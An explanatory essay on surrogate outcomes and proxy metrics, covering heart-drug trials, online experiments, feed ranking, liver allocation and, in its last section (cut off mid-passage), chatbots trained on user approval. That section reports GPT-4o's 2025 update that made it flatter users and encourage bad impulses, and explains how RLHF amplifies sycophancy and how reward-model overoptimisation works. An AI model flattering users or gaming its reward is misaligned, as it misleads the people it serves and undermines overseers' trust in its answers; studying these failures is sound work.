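A quick measure can stand in for a slow result when it captures an action's full effect on that result. Researchers call such a measure a surrogate. Correlation with the slow result isn't enough. In one well-known failure, heart drugs controlled patients' irregular heartbeats but increased deaths. Online companies and health services also act on early figures, which they can check directly only by following some people until the slow result is known.

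### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

In the 1980s, doctors knew that people who had survived a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly if their hearts often produced extra beats. Several drugs suppressed the extra beats, so many doctors prescribed them, hoping to prevent deaths. A heart monitor could show within days whether a drug suppressed the extra beats, but finding out whether it saved lives meant following hundreds of patients for months or years.

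The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested drugs that suppress extra heartbeats at 27 centres between 1986 and 1989. Its investigators first gave patients the drugs and used a monitor to check whether the extra beats became much less frequent. Only the patients who responded, just over 1,700, entered the main comparison. The investigators then randomly gave each patient either the drug that had worked or a placebo, without telling patients or doctors which. Everyone who received a drug in the main comparison had therefore already shown the improvement doctors were looking for.

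The investigators stopped two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, early because too many patients were dying. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs had died (8.3 per cent), compared with 26 of the 743 on matching placebos (3.5 per cent). Abnormal heart rhythms caused 43 of the deaths on the drugs and 16 of those on placebo. Drugs of this kind can provoke dangerous rhythms, so a patient could have fewer extra beats and still be more likely to die of one. Doctors now avoid these drugs after a heart attack or use them very cautiously.

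### Prentice's criterion and the surrogate paradox

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice published a criterion for a valid surrogate. Once researchers know a patient's surrogate result, knowing which treatment the patient had must tell them nothing more about the outcome. If A is the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the later outcome, then

P(Y | S, A) = P(Y | S)

The surrogate also has to predict the outcome. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that the criterion for a surrogate requires that the treatment affect the outcome only through the surrogate, and that no unmeasured factor influence both the surrogate and the outcome.

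An invented trial with 100 patients in each arm shows what can happen when the criterion fails.

| Arm | Extra beats | Patients | Death rate | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | Suppressed | 20 | 5% | 1 |
| Untreated | Not suppressed | 80 | 10% | 8 |
| Treated | Suppressed | 80 | 12% | 9.6 |
| Treated | Not suppressed | 20 | 17% | 3.4 |

The drug raises the number of patients with suppressed beats from 20 to 80, but deaths also rise, from 9 to 13. In both arms, patients with suppressed beats have a death rate 5 percentage points lower than the others, so suppression seems to be a good sign. But among patients with the same surrogate result, the death rate is 7 points higher for those on the drug, which violates Prentice's criterion. If the drug had affected survival only through suppression, the untreated death rates would have applied to the treated patients too, and only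 6 of them would have died. Something else the drug does caused the other 7 deaths.

This is an example of the surrogate paradox, in which a surrogate gives the wrong sign for the long-run effect. Researchers can't rule it out by checking that the surrogate predicts survival, even in each trial arm separately.

The second restriction can fail on its own. Suppose suppressing extra beats doesn't improve survival, and the 20 untreated patients with few extra beats have healthier hearts. A harmless drug that suppresses extra beats in another 60 patients would leave deaths at 9, although we would expect 6 from the surrogate. This would be the causal form of Goodhart's law, like taking up basketball to grow taller.

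Prentice's criterion also applies to one particular treatment. A surrogate that works for one drug may mislead doctors about another drug with different side effects. To test the criterion directly for a new drug, researchers must wait to learn how many treated patients died, and a surrogate is meant to avoid that wait.

### The surrogate index

The economists Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang proposed combining several early measures into a surrogate index, which predicts the later outcome. The invented broadband company could use one to judge its call-centre software after a month, although it wants to know whether customers will still be there in three years. It would need three steps:

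1. Using records of past customers, train a model to predict whether somebody stayed for three years from their first month of calls, faults and complaints.
2. Give the new software to a random half of calls from new customers for a month, keeping each customer in the same half, and apply the model to every customer's records.
3. Compare the average prediction in the two halves.

The difference is the estimated effect on three-year retention. The index is E[Y | S, X], the average outcome (Y) among past customers with the same early measures (S) and the same information known to the company beforehand (X).

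*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions behind the method. The first is that no unmeasured factor affects both who gets the treatment and how they fare, which random assignment ensures. The second, surrogacy, is Prentice's criterion applied to all the early measures together. The third, comparability, is that the early measures predict the outcome in the same way in the old records and in the experiment. Comparability would be doubtful if, say, a cheaper competitor had entered the market since the company collected its records.

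Surrogacy is the hardest assumption to defend, because a month-long experiment contains no three-year outcomes to test it against. Adding early measures makes it more plausible if they cover more of the ways the software could affect customers, and choosing such measures requires knowing what those ways are. For example, a follow-up survey might identify discouraged customers whom the call records miss, but only someone who expected customers to give up quietly would think to add one to the index.

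The same applies to the invented drug. An index trained on untreated patients would predict 6 deaths among the treated ones, however many old records it used. To do better, the researchers would need a reason to suspect that the drug provokes dangerous heart rhythms, and an early measure of those rhythms.

Still, the index has worked in practice. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared estimates from the index with estimates from 18 months of actual revenue and found them indistinguishable after the first month. Rules that targeted customers by their revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the existing practice. Rules based on the index did about as well as rules based on actual 18-month revenue, although that comparison had little statistical power.

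### Advertising that people learn to ignore

Online companies have run many more experiments than doctors have. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Large platforms each run 10,000 or more experiments a year, and most last between three days and three months. Managers care mainly about results over a quarter or a year, so they predict those results from early effects, often using measures of short-term engagement such as clicks and return visits.

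In advertising, the early effect can be badly misleading. A search engine that shows more ads earns more straight away, but users may gradually learn to ignore them, which is known as ads blindness. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang measured it at Google in *Focusing on the Long-term* (2015). They showed different numbers of ads to randomly chosen groups of users for weeks, then showed all the groups the same ads and compared how often they clicked. Any remaining difference had to come from what users had learned.

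Sigerson and colleagues report that the learned effect at Google followed a simple curve that rose steeply at first and then levelled off. On mobile phones it was still growing after many weeks. Hohnhold and colleagues also found that people became more willing to click after seeing relevant ads that led to good pages. Google used these findings when it halved the number of ads in its mobile search results.

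In a made-up example with a curve of the same shape, a company shows 10 per cent more ads. At first people click on each ad as often as before, but their clicks per ad eventually fall by 15 per cent. The fall after t days is 15 × (1 − e^(−t/60)) per cent.

| Time since the change | Fall in clicks per ad | Change in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| First day | About 0% | +10% |
| 2 weeks | 3.1% | +6.6% |
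| 60 days | 9.5% | −0.4% |
| 180 days | 14.3% | −5.7% |
| Eventually | 15% | −6.5% |

A two-week test would lead the company to adopt a change that loses money, because the users' reaction keeps growing until it outweighs the immediate gain from showing more ads. An analyst who knows that people learn in this way can fit the curve to several weeks of data and estimate where it will level off, but a small error in the early data can change that estimate a lot.

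Pandora, an American music-streaming company, ran an advertising experiment for 21 months. Some effects were more than twice as large after a year as after two months. Researchers also used the experiment to check estimates of the long-term effects made from ordinary records. They tried several standard methods, including some with detailed statistical controls, and often got biased answers, sometimes with the wrong sign. One reason for the bias is that people with more free time use a service more both now and later, so early use predicts later use even if increasing early use doesn't increase later use. Any surrogate index that relies on such records is at serious risk of similar bias.

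### How often do early results reverse?

Most of the workshop's participants thought that early and late effects usually have the same sign. Microsoft found no experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. In a Netflix review of 200 experiments, decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months 95 per cent of the time.

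The Netflix figure is less impressive than it sounds, because many product changes make little difference and two tests can easily give the same result for those. *PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) reports that 79 per cent of the changes that passed on the early data would also have passed on the later data, so about a fifth of those launches would have been premature. Two months is also a short wait, given that the Pandora effects kept growing for a year.

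The known cases in which a short-term gain became a long-term loss have recognisable causes. Microsoft's search engine Bing once deliberately gave users worse results. At first they put more effort into refining their searches, which would look like greater use of the service, but they gradually lost confidence and came back less often. Games companies can get more money from players for a while and then lose them. A manager who understands these patterns knows which experiments to extend, even if most can stop after two weeks.

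The experiments also provide less evidence than you would expect from their number. Companies stop changes that look bad from the start, so the experiments that run for a long time mostly test changes that started reasonably well. They show little about whether a bad start would have led to a good result. Sigerson and colleagues call for a systematic record of how effects develop, including the effects of ordinary changes.

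### Checking a measure against past experiments

If a company has run enough long experiments, it can check how well an early measure would have guided its decisions. Plotting each experiment's effect on the early measure against its effect on the later outcome is the obvious method, but it can show a relationship where none exists.

If the treatment group in an experiment happens to include more keen users, its early and late figures will both look better, even if the product change did nothing. Both will look worse if the control group happens to get more of them. A plot of early against late results from many such experiments will therefore show a rising line. Analysts can demonstrate this by shuffling users between the groups at random, which removes any real effect but leaves the line in place.

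One remedy is to split each experiment's users in half at random, then estimate the early effect from one half and the late effect from the other. Both halves experienced the same change, but chance differences between the treatment and control groups in one half are independent of those in the other, so they no longer create a false relationship between the two estimates. Another remedy is to test a decision rule directly, by estimating what would have happened to the later outcome if the company had followed the rule in past experiments.

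PROXIMA, the tool that Amudala proposes, gives each early measure a score between 0 and 1:

R = 0.6C + 0.2D + 0.2(1 − F)

C is the correlation between early and late effects across experiments, rescaled so that −1 becomes 0 and 1 stays 1. D is the share of experiments in which the two effects have the same sign. F, the fragility rate, is the share of user groups in which the early effect has the opposite sign to the overall late effect. F is meant to reveal measures that look good on average but mislead the company about some groups, such as its heaviest users.

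Amudala tested the tool on two public data sets. The first came from a single advertising trial with about 14 million observations, which Amudala divided at random into 50 simulated experiments. The second covered 7,176 users of a short-video service, and its 30 simulated experiments compared personalised recommendations with random ones. The best early measure for advertising scored 0.80 (C = 0.71, D = 1, F = 0.13). It scored 0.62 for video, where F was 0.68. Decisions based on this measure agreed with the later outcome in 98.4 per cent of cases, averaged over the two data sets.

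That agreement is weak evidence because the later outcome supported launching in 79 of the 80 simulated experiments, and the early measure supported it in all 80. Launching everything without looking at the data would have done equally well. The test therefore couldn't show whether the tool protects a company from a harmful change that improves the early figures, which is the case that matters. Choosing the measure with the highest correlation also led to the same decisions as using the full score.

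Another weakness of the advertising results is that all 50 experiments were random pieces of one trial, so they shared the same true effect and differed only by chance. The correlation in C may largely reflect shared noise, which splitting each experiment would remove. Amudala acknowledges that simulated experiments are less varied than real ones, that some sign changes in small groups may be accidental, and that the tool ignores effects that change over time. A much better test would use a company's real long-run experiments.

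Even a measure that passed such a test could fail once teams started aiming for it. In past experiments, people active on day 7 may have been more likely to be active on day 60. A team that sends everyone a notification on day 7 will raise activity that day without necessarily changing activity on day 60. For this reason, the workshop's participants mostly trusted a surrogate only for the same kind of change it had worked for before.

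### The UK's liver transplant score

Some decisions depend on outcomes that take too long to measure in an experiment. Since 2018, the UK has used a Transplant Benefit Score to match many donated livers with adults on a national waiting list. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs the scheme, defines the score as a patient's estimated five-year survival with a particular liver minus their estimated five-year survival while waiting. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer.

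The official aim of the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm is to give livers to the people who will gain most life from them, but it uses survival over five years as a stand-in for survival over a lifetime. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues say the developers chose five years because that was the longest follow-up readily available.

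The limit works against younger patients. Researchers modelled scores for 1,808 people who had attended Scotland's liver transplant unit, and whose disease was about equally severe in the younger and older age groups. These are the medians:

| | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
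| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The score caps predicted survival at five years, or about 1,826 days. Suppose a new liver would give a younger patient 30 years of life and an older one 12. The score leaves out 25 of the younger patient's years and 7 of the older patient's, so the difference between their scores mostly reflects how soon each would die without a transplant.

A patient group explained this problem to the scheme's designers in 2015, three years before the scheme began. In 2023, BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reported that younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than patients over 60. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that it had to make difficult decisions and that the system was saving lives. The scheme's developers, Allen, Taylor and colleagues, give evidence that it saves lives in *Transplant benefit-based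 offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, which found that deaths on the waiting list had fallen and that survival after transplants had not suffered. They also said that the scheme's managers were monitoring it for groups at a disadvantage.

Fewer deaths on the waiting list are a benefit, but they don't show that the score maximises years of life. Narayanan and colleagues point out that predicted survival after a transplant is about 4.5 years for most groups of patients, so it hardly affects the ranking. The score mainly identifies people who will die soon without a transplant. The researchers suspect that deaths fell because of this and the simultaneous change from regional to national offering of livers.

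Putting those people first is a reasonable policy in itself, since a patient who can expect to survive two more years can wait longer. The British Liver Trust, a charity that helped to consult patients on the scheme, describes three possible goals: helping the sickest people first (need), getting the most years from each liver (utility), and adding the most years to a patient's life (benefit). The scheme's official goal is benefit. Longer follow-up would bring the score closer to that goal, but would also favour younger patients over some older ones who are closer to death.

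Waiting harms patients in ways that none of the survival estimates include. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response from seven patient organisations, quotes someone who was too ill to work by the second year of a three-year wait. The organisations asked NHS Blood and Transplant to take account of quality of life, and to consider giving more weight to years gained beyond the fifth now that more data exist.

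An official review committee has since recommended larger changes. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a September 2025 statement on a draft of the committee's report, describes a score that would assess patients' need, including their quality of life where doctors can measure it. In the draft, the committee also recommended an appeals process and said that the new scheme should not use age without adjustment. Scoring patients by need would largely end the attempt to predict who gains the most years, rather than extend that prediction beyond five years.

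In December, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the committee had finished and that its recommendations would move to implementation. In July 2026, NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* web page still described the Transplant Benefit Score as the current system.

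## What did ranking by engagement do to users?

Ranking by engagement showed Twitter users angrier and more partisan posts than a date-ordered feed would have. Users were also less keen to see the political posts it selected than those in the date-ordered feed. Engagement is recorded user activity such as clicks, replies, watch time and return visits. Experiments have had mixed results on whether these feeds also change political attitudes, and the changes they have found are mostly small. In 2026 a jury and a judge in the United States held large platforms responsible for harm to young people, but neither decision separated the effect of ranking from that of other features.

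### How a feed scores posts

A feed is the list of posts that a platform selects and orders for each user. To build it, software takes a set of candidate posts and predicts what the user would do with each one. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, report that in April 2023 Twitter's software predicted ten kinds of engagement. They included retweeting, replying, watching a video in the tweet, and staying on the tweet for at least two minutes. The software then gives each prediction a weight and adds them up:

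score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(watching the video) + …

Models trained on past activity make the predictions, but people at the company choose the weights. Twitter, which became X in July 2023, published some of its code that year. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) cite that code in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* and write that a predicted reply can count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like.

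Suppose a feed uses only those two predictions, with weights of 1 for a like and 27 for a reply. The chances in this table are invented.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 20% | 1% | 0.47 |
| A politician's insult | 2% | 4% | 1.10 |

The insult goes to the top of the feed even though the user is ten times as likely to like the photo. With any reply weight below 6, the photo would come first. Both sets of predictions may be perfectly accurate, in which case better models wouldn't change the order. The order depends on how much someone at the company thought a reply was worth, and a reply can be angry as well as friendly.

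### YouTube and Facebook change their targets

YouTube's recommendations depended largely on clicks until 2012, when the company switched to watch time. In *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (2016), Google engineers Covington, Adams and Sargin explain that ranking by clicks often promotes deceptive videos that viewers don't finish. A misleading title is less likely to keep someone watching for ten minutes than to get them to click. Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube executive, recalled in *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021) that views fell by 20 per cent immediately after the change.

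Watch time was probably a better proxy than clicks, but it doesn't show whether viewers are glad they watched. YouTube later asked some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counted watch time as valued only if the rating was four or five. Most people don't answer surveys, so the company trained another model to predict the ratings they would have given.

In January 2018 Facebook announced that it would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially conversations between friends and family, over passive reading and watching. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal published the point system behind the change in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, using internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had copied. A like was worth one point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without text five, and a significant comment 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points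 according to how the people involved were connected.

In the documents, Facebook's own researchers also warned that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Political parties in Europe told the company that they were publishing more negative posts because of the new ranking, and one party's staff in Poland estimated that the negative share had risen from 50 to 80 per cent. Facebook had chosen its weights to encourage friendly conversation, but people who wanted an audience found that arguments earned the same points. A company spokesperson replied that political divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed.

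*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Washington Post, 2021) describes a later correction. Facebook had counted an angry emoji as five likes, and by 2019 its data scientists had found that posts with many angry reactions were especially likely to contain misinformation or low-quality news. In 2020 the company cut the emoji's weight to zero. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and were just as active as before.

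This is useful evidence that one bad weight did damage without raising engagement. However, it comes from leaked summaries of internal work, and outside researchers couldn't check the experiments.

### Impulses and considered preferences

YouTube and Facebook both used what people do as evidence of what they want. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan argue that judging happiness by engagement would mislead even a company that cared only about its users' happiness, because people often act on impulses they wouldn't endorse on reflection.

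In their model, a user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. The reflective side weighs each post against other ways of spending the time, but it decides whether to continue only when the impulsive side doesn't want the next post.

Here is a simplified version with made-up numbers. A feed has ten good posts, each worth 2 points more to the user than the time it takes. Every later post is worth 1 point less than the time it takes. On reflection, the user would stop after the tenth, but before each further post there is some chance that impulse keeps them reading.

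| Chance that impulse wins each time | Average number of posts read | Average net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11 | 19 |
| 90% | 19 | 11 |
| 96% | 34 | −4 |

A company that made its feed more compulsive would see reading triple while the benefit to the user disappeared. In the last row, the user would be better off without the app and might eventually delete it. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, engagement likewise climbs steadily until users suddenly quit.

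More engagement can also mean that the user is better off. If the company found five more good posts and left the chance of an impulse at 50 per cent, the user would read 16 posts on average and gain 29 points. A user who read ten good posts and six bad ones would gain only 14. The company's activity records would look the same in both cases, so it would need other evidence to tell them apart, such as what users say when asked.

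### What Twitter users said they wanted

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users and used their browsers to collect the first ten tweets in each user's engagement-based feed and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about all of these tweets, mixed together in random order.

Twitter's engagement ranking showed users angrier tweets than a feed in date order did, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how much the tweets in date order varied). The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to political opponents, by 0.24 SD each, and they left readers feeling worse about the other side, by 0.17 SD. Comparing the two feeds helps separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of users' own choices, since people who follow angry accounts will see angry tweets in any order.

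The researchers also asked users whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. Overall, users slightly preferred the tweets Twitter selected to those in date order (by 0.06 SD), but for political tweets they preferred date order (by 0.18 SD). So engagement was a tolerable proxy for what users said they wanted in general, but a poor one for political tweets. Twitter's internal tests had found that its ranking made people spend more time on the site, so a manager who looked only at time spent would have missed the problem with political tweets.

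Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets each user had rated highest. It contained less anger and partisanship, but mainly because it dropped tweets that came from the user's opponents or attacked the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. When the researchers broke ties between equally rated tweets by choosing the less hostile one, they reduced attacks without giving users more of their own side's views.

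Showing people more posts from political opponents doesn't reliably reduce polarisation either. *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* describes a field experiment on American Twitter in which polarisation increased after people saw posts from opinion leaders of the opposing party.

The third feed drew on only about 20 tweets, half of them picked by Twitter's own ranking. A company with millions of tweets might find civil posts from the other side that users would welcome. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey, and the study recorded their feeds at a single point in time.

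### Why replies may be a bad signal

Epstein and colleagues investigated why users' engagement differs from their stated preferences. In September and October 2024, they collected the feeds of 715 American X users and used a language model to label the values each post expressed, such as tradition, caring or personal achievement. They compared these with the values the users said were important.

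The accounts people followed tended to post things that matched their values, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. (A rank correlation is 1 when two lists are in the same order and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.) The values that X's ranking promoted from among those posts had a correlation of −0.15 with users' own values. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the correlation for Republicans was slightly above zero.

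People usually liked and reposted posts that fitted their values. The posts they replied to fitted much less well, and Democrats' replies on average went to posts that conflicted with their values. Replies made up 6.8 per cent of engagement but have a very large weight in the ranking score. Epstein and colleagues suspect a feedback loop: people reply to posts they object to, the software predicts more replies to similar posts, and those posts move up the feed.

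The study hasn't shown that this happens. It found correlations but didn't change anyone's feed, and its data on individual engagement covered only 961 events from 149 people. An experiment that lowered the weight on replies for a random half of users would be a much better test, but X would have to run it or let researchers do so.

### Do hostile posts change political attitudes?

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested whether feeds can change people's politics as well as annoy them. It appeared in Science in 2025 under a different title. Affective polarisation is dislike of people who support the other party. In the summer of 2024, a browser extension reordered the X feeds of 1,256 Americans. After three ordinary days, it moved hostile political posts down one group's feeds and added more of them to another's for a week.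 Each group had a control group whose feeds stayed the same.

A language model scored political posts on eight signs of hostility, such as support for undemocratic practices or opposition to working with the other party, and counted a post as hostile if it showed at least four. Before the experiment, such posts made up about a tenth of the average feed. People who saw fewer of them became 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale (95 per cent confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). People who saw more became 2.48 degrees colder (95 per cent confidence interval 0.17 to 4.79). The extra hostile posts also made people angrier and sadder while scrolling, but there was no significant difference in emotions in the survey afterwards.

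Neither change had a significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts. That suggests X could show fewer hostile posts without losing much engagement, though the experiment was too small to rule out a modest drop. The result also weakens the simplest explanation for why these posts are in the feed, which is that hostility attracts engagement. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. Piccardi and colleagues still think that engagement ranking probably promotes hostile posts, because it promotes politics in general.

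### The 2020 election studies

The largest earlier experiments found no effect on polarisation. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta moved randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) report in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* that these users spent substantially less time on the platforms, but their polarisation, political knowledge and other key attitudes did not change significantly over three months. Related experiments that removed reshared posts, or showed people less from sources that agreed with them, didn't change polarisation either.

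These results are a serious objection to the idea that engagement ranking drives political hostility. But they don't directly contradict Piccardi and colleagues, because putting a feed in date order changes much more than moving hostile posts down does. On Facebook, the date-ordered feed had fewer uncivil posts and more posts from moderate friends, but it also had more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Those changes could have offset each other.

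Switching off a ranking system may also come too late to reveal its effects. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) examined this in an experiment with 4,965 American users in the summer of 2023. The researchers randomly assigned people to X's ranked feed or its date-ordered feed for about seven weeks, and analysed the results separately by which feed people had used before.

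People who switched from date order to the ranked feed became more engaged, and their views on policy and current events shifted to the right by 0.12 SD. For example, they were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues such as immigration and crime. People who switched from the ranked feed to date order showed no comparable change, probably because the ranked feed had led them to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing. By the end, about 12 per cent of those who switched to the ranked feed followed a conservative account, compared with 8 per cent of those who stayed in date order.

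So an experiment that only turns ranking off can miss lasting effects of turning it on. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on affective polarisation in either direction, however, so their results don't support the claim about polarisation. Only 24 per cent of users had chosen date order before the experiment, and they may have reacted differently from people who had always accepted the default. The rightward shift can't be attributed to engagement weights alone, because the experiment compared X's entire ranking system with date order.

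All these experiments changed the feeds of a small number of people while everyone else's stayed the same. The Polish party turned negative because Facebook changed the ranking for all its voters at once. If politicians and journalists write differently to suit a ranking system, that affects people in both the treatment and control groups, so comparing the groups won't reveal it.

### Six months of alternative rankings

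*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) is the longest test of different ranking targets. It ran on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 people to either the platforms' normal ranking or one of five alternatives. Some alternatives moved constructive posts up, while others added reliable news or replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties.

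Averaged over the five alternatives, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees out of 100. The researchers compare this with the gap's long-run growth in the United States of about 0.6 degrees a year. This comparison makes the effect sound larger than it is, since few people would notice a shift of 1.5 degrees. The researchers found no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy or support for political violence.

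Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's resource model, a company that has fully optimised its proxy can improve an omitted feature only by giving up some of the proxy. If X's proxy was time spent on a desktop computer, X apparently hadn't fully optimised it, and could have had slightly less polarised users who also stayed longer.

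However, users reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 SD. The feed with added news reduced polarisation by 0.044 SD, among the largest effects of the five, but worsened users' experience by 0.068 SD. A feed that moved constructive posts up and toxic ones down reduced polarisation about as much without significantly worsening users' experience. This makes it the more promising design, although its results weren't reliably different from those of a version that only moved constructive posts up.

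The extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones, so the effects might be larger if a platform changed everyone's feed on every device. People who publish for a living might also then learn to imitate whatever the new ranking rewards, as they did after 2018.

### The 2026 court cases

Thousands of American lawsuits accuse social media companies of designing their products to keep children hooked. In the first to reach trial, a young woman in Los Angeles sued over harm to her mental health. On 25 March 2026 the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded her $6 million, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026).

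Meta and YouTube asked for a new trial or a judgment in their favour despite the verdict, as *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether in Addiction Liability Case* (2026) reports. The judge refused in June, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Both companies appealed in July, as ABC News reported in *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026) and later in *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

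In a separate case brought by New Mexico, a jury found on 24 March that Meta had misled the public about the risks its sites posed to young users' mental health and safety, and ordered it to pay $375 million, according to KANW's *New Mexico judge orders Meta to pay $567M* (2026). The penalty was $5,000 for each of 75,000 violations, according to ConsumerAffairs' *New Mexico court victory puts Meta under mounting legal pressure*.

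In August, after a further trial without a jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance and ordered the company to pay another $567 million. He wrote that their purpose and effect was to "optimize engagement, including in ways that are detrimental to teenagers' health and safety" (quoted in *Meta ordered by New Mexico judge to pay $567 million*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). He compared Meta to a factory whose pollution harms people outside its walls.

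The judge ordered Meta to stop sending notifications to minors at certain hours and to show them a weekly banner with sources of help. But he ruled that he couldn't order changes to the ranking algorithm, infinite scroll or autoplay. According to KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds 'historic' victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026), he cited the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and Section 230, a 1996 law that shields platforms from liability for what their users publish. Meta said it would appeal.

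Meta also settled with nearly every American state and territory on 26 August. *Meta, TikTok Cases Show How AGs May Redefine Governance* (Kanefield, Kron and Craghan, 2026) values the settlement at $17.1 billion, while The Korea Times reports up to $18 billion and says that Meta agreed to change Instagram and Facebook. In October, Meta settled with two teenagers as a second Los Angeles trial was starting, leaving Snap, Snapchat's owner, as the only remaining defendant. Neither settlement establishes that the claims were true.

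The Los Angeles jurors thought the companies had designed their products carelessly and harmed one user. Their verdict doesn't show how much a different ranking metric would have helped her, or how many other users the companies harmed. The teenagers in the second trial blamed autoplay and infinite scroll, which a platform could keep even if it showed posts in date order. The New Mexico jury judged what Meta had told the public. Judge Biedscheid's ruling deals most directly with engagement as a target, but he too considered the platforms as a whole, including contact between children and sexual predators.

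The companies deny that they designed their platforms to addict young people. Meta says that it has built safety tools for more than a decade and been open about how hard it is to remove harmful content, and that the New Mexico case misrepresents the facts. Feed experiments do little to support either side. Gauthier et al. and Stray et al. found no effect on well-being, but their experiments were designed mostly to study politics and compared ways of ranking posts for people who already used social media. The teenagers in the second Los Angeles case say they started using YouTube as early as age 3 and the other platforms at about 9.

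## What happened when chatbots were trained on users' approval?

In April 2025 OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training of GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models. It withdrew the update within days because the chatbot had started to flatter people and encourage their bad impulses. OpenAI believes the ratings contributed, but neither of its public accounts includes a test that isolates their effect. Later experiments found that flattering chatbots make people more convinced they are in the right in personal quarrels, although ordinary chatbots can improve other kinds of decisions.

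### From ratings to a score

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so designers ask people to compare answers. Raters see two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. The designers then train a reward model, which gives every answer a score that predicts these choices. In the widely used Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

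P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance. An answer that leads by one point has a 73 per cent chance.

In the next stage, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training software adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. Designers usually limit how far the chatbot can move from a reference policy, here the chatbot as it was before this stage. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It can go wrong if the reward model predicts raters' choices badly or if raters prefer a worse answer.

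Raters may prefer sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) explain how training can turn a mild preference for agreement into a strong habit. In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of optimisation, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

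Suppose a user says something false. The original chatbot agrees 30 per cent of the time and otherwise corrects the user. Raters choose the answer that agrees in 62 per cent of comparisons, so the reward model scores it half a point higher.

| Strength of optimisation (β) | Share of answers that agree with the user |
|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 30% |
| 1 | 41% |
| 4 | 76% |
| 8 | 96% |

Although raters preferred the correction in 38 per cent of comparisons, strong optimisation nearly eliminates it. Training can't amplify a behaviour that the original chatbot never shows, so a chatbot that always corrected this mistake would keep correcting it. In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often scored agreement higher, and that this changed the chatbot's behaviour in every configuration they considered.

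### Pushing the score too far

The other source of error is the reward model itself. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when training relies on an imperfect one. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which the researchers used to train smaller reward models. They then optimised language models against the smaller models' scores and checked the gold score throughout.

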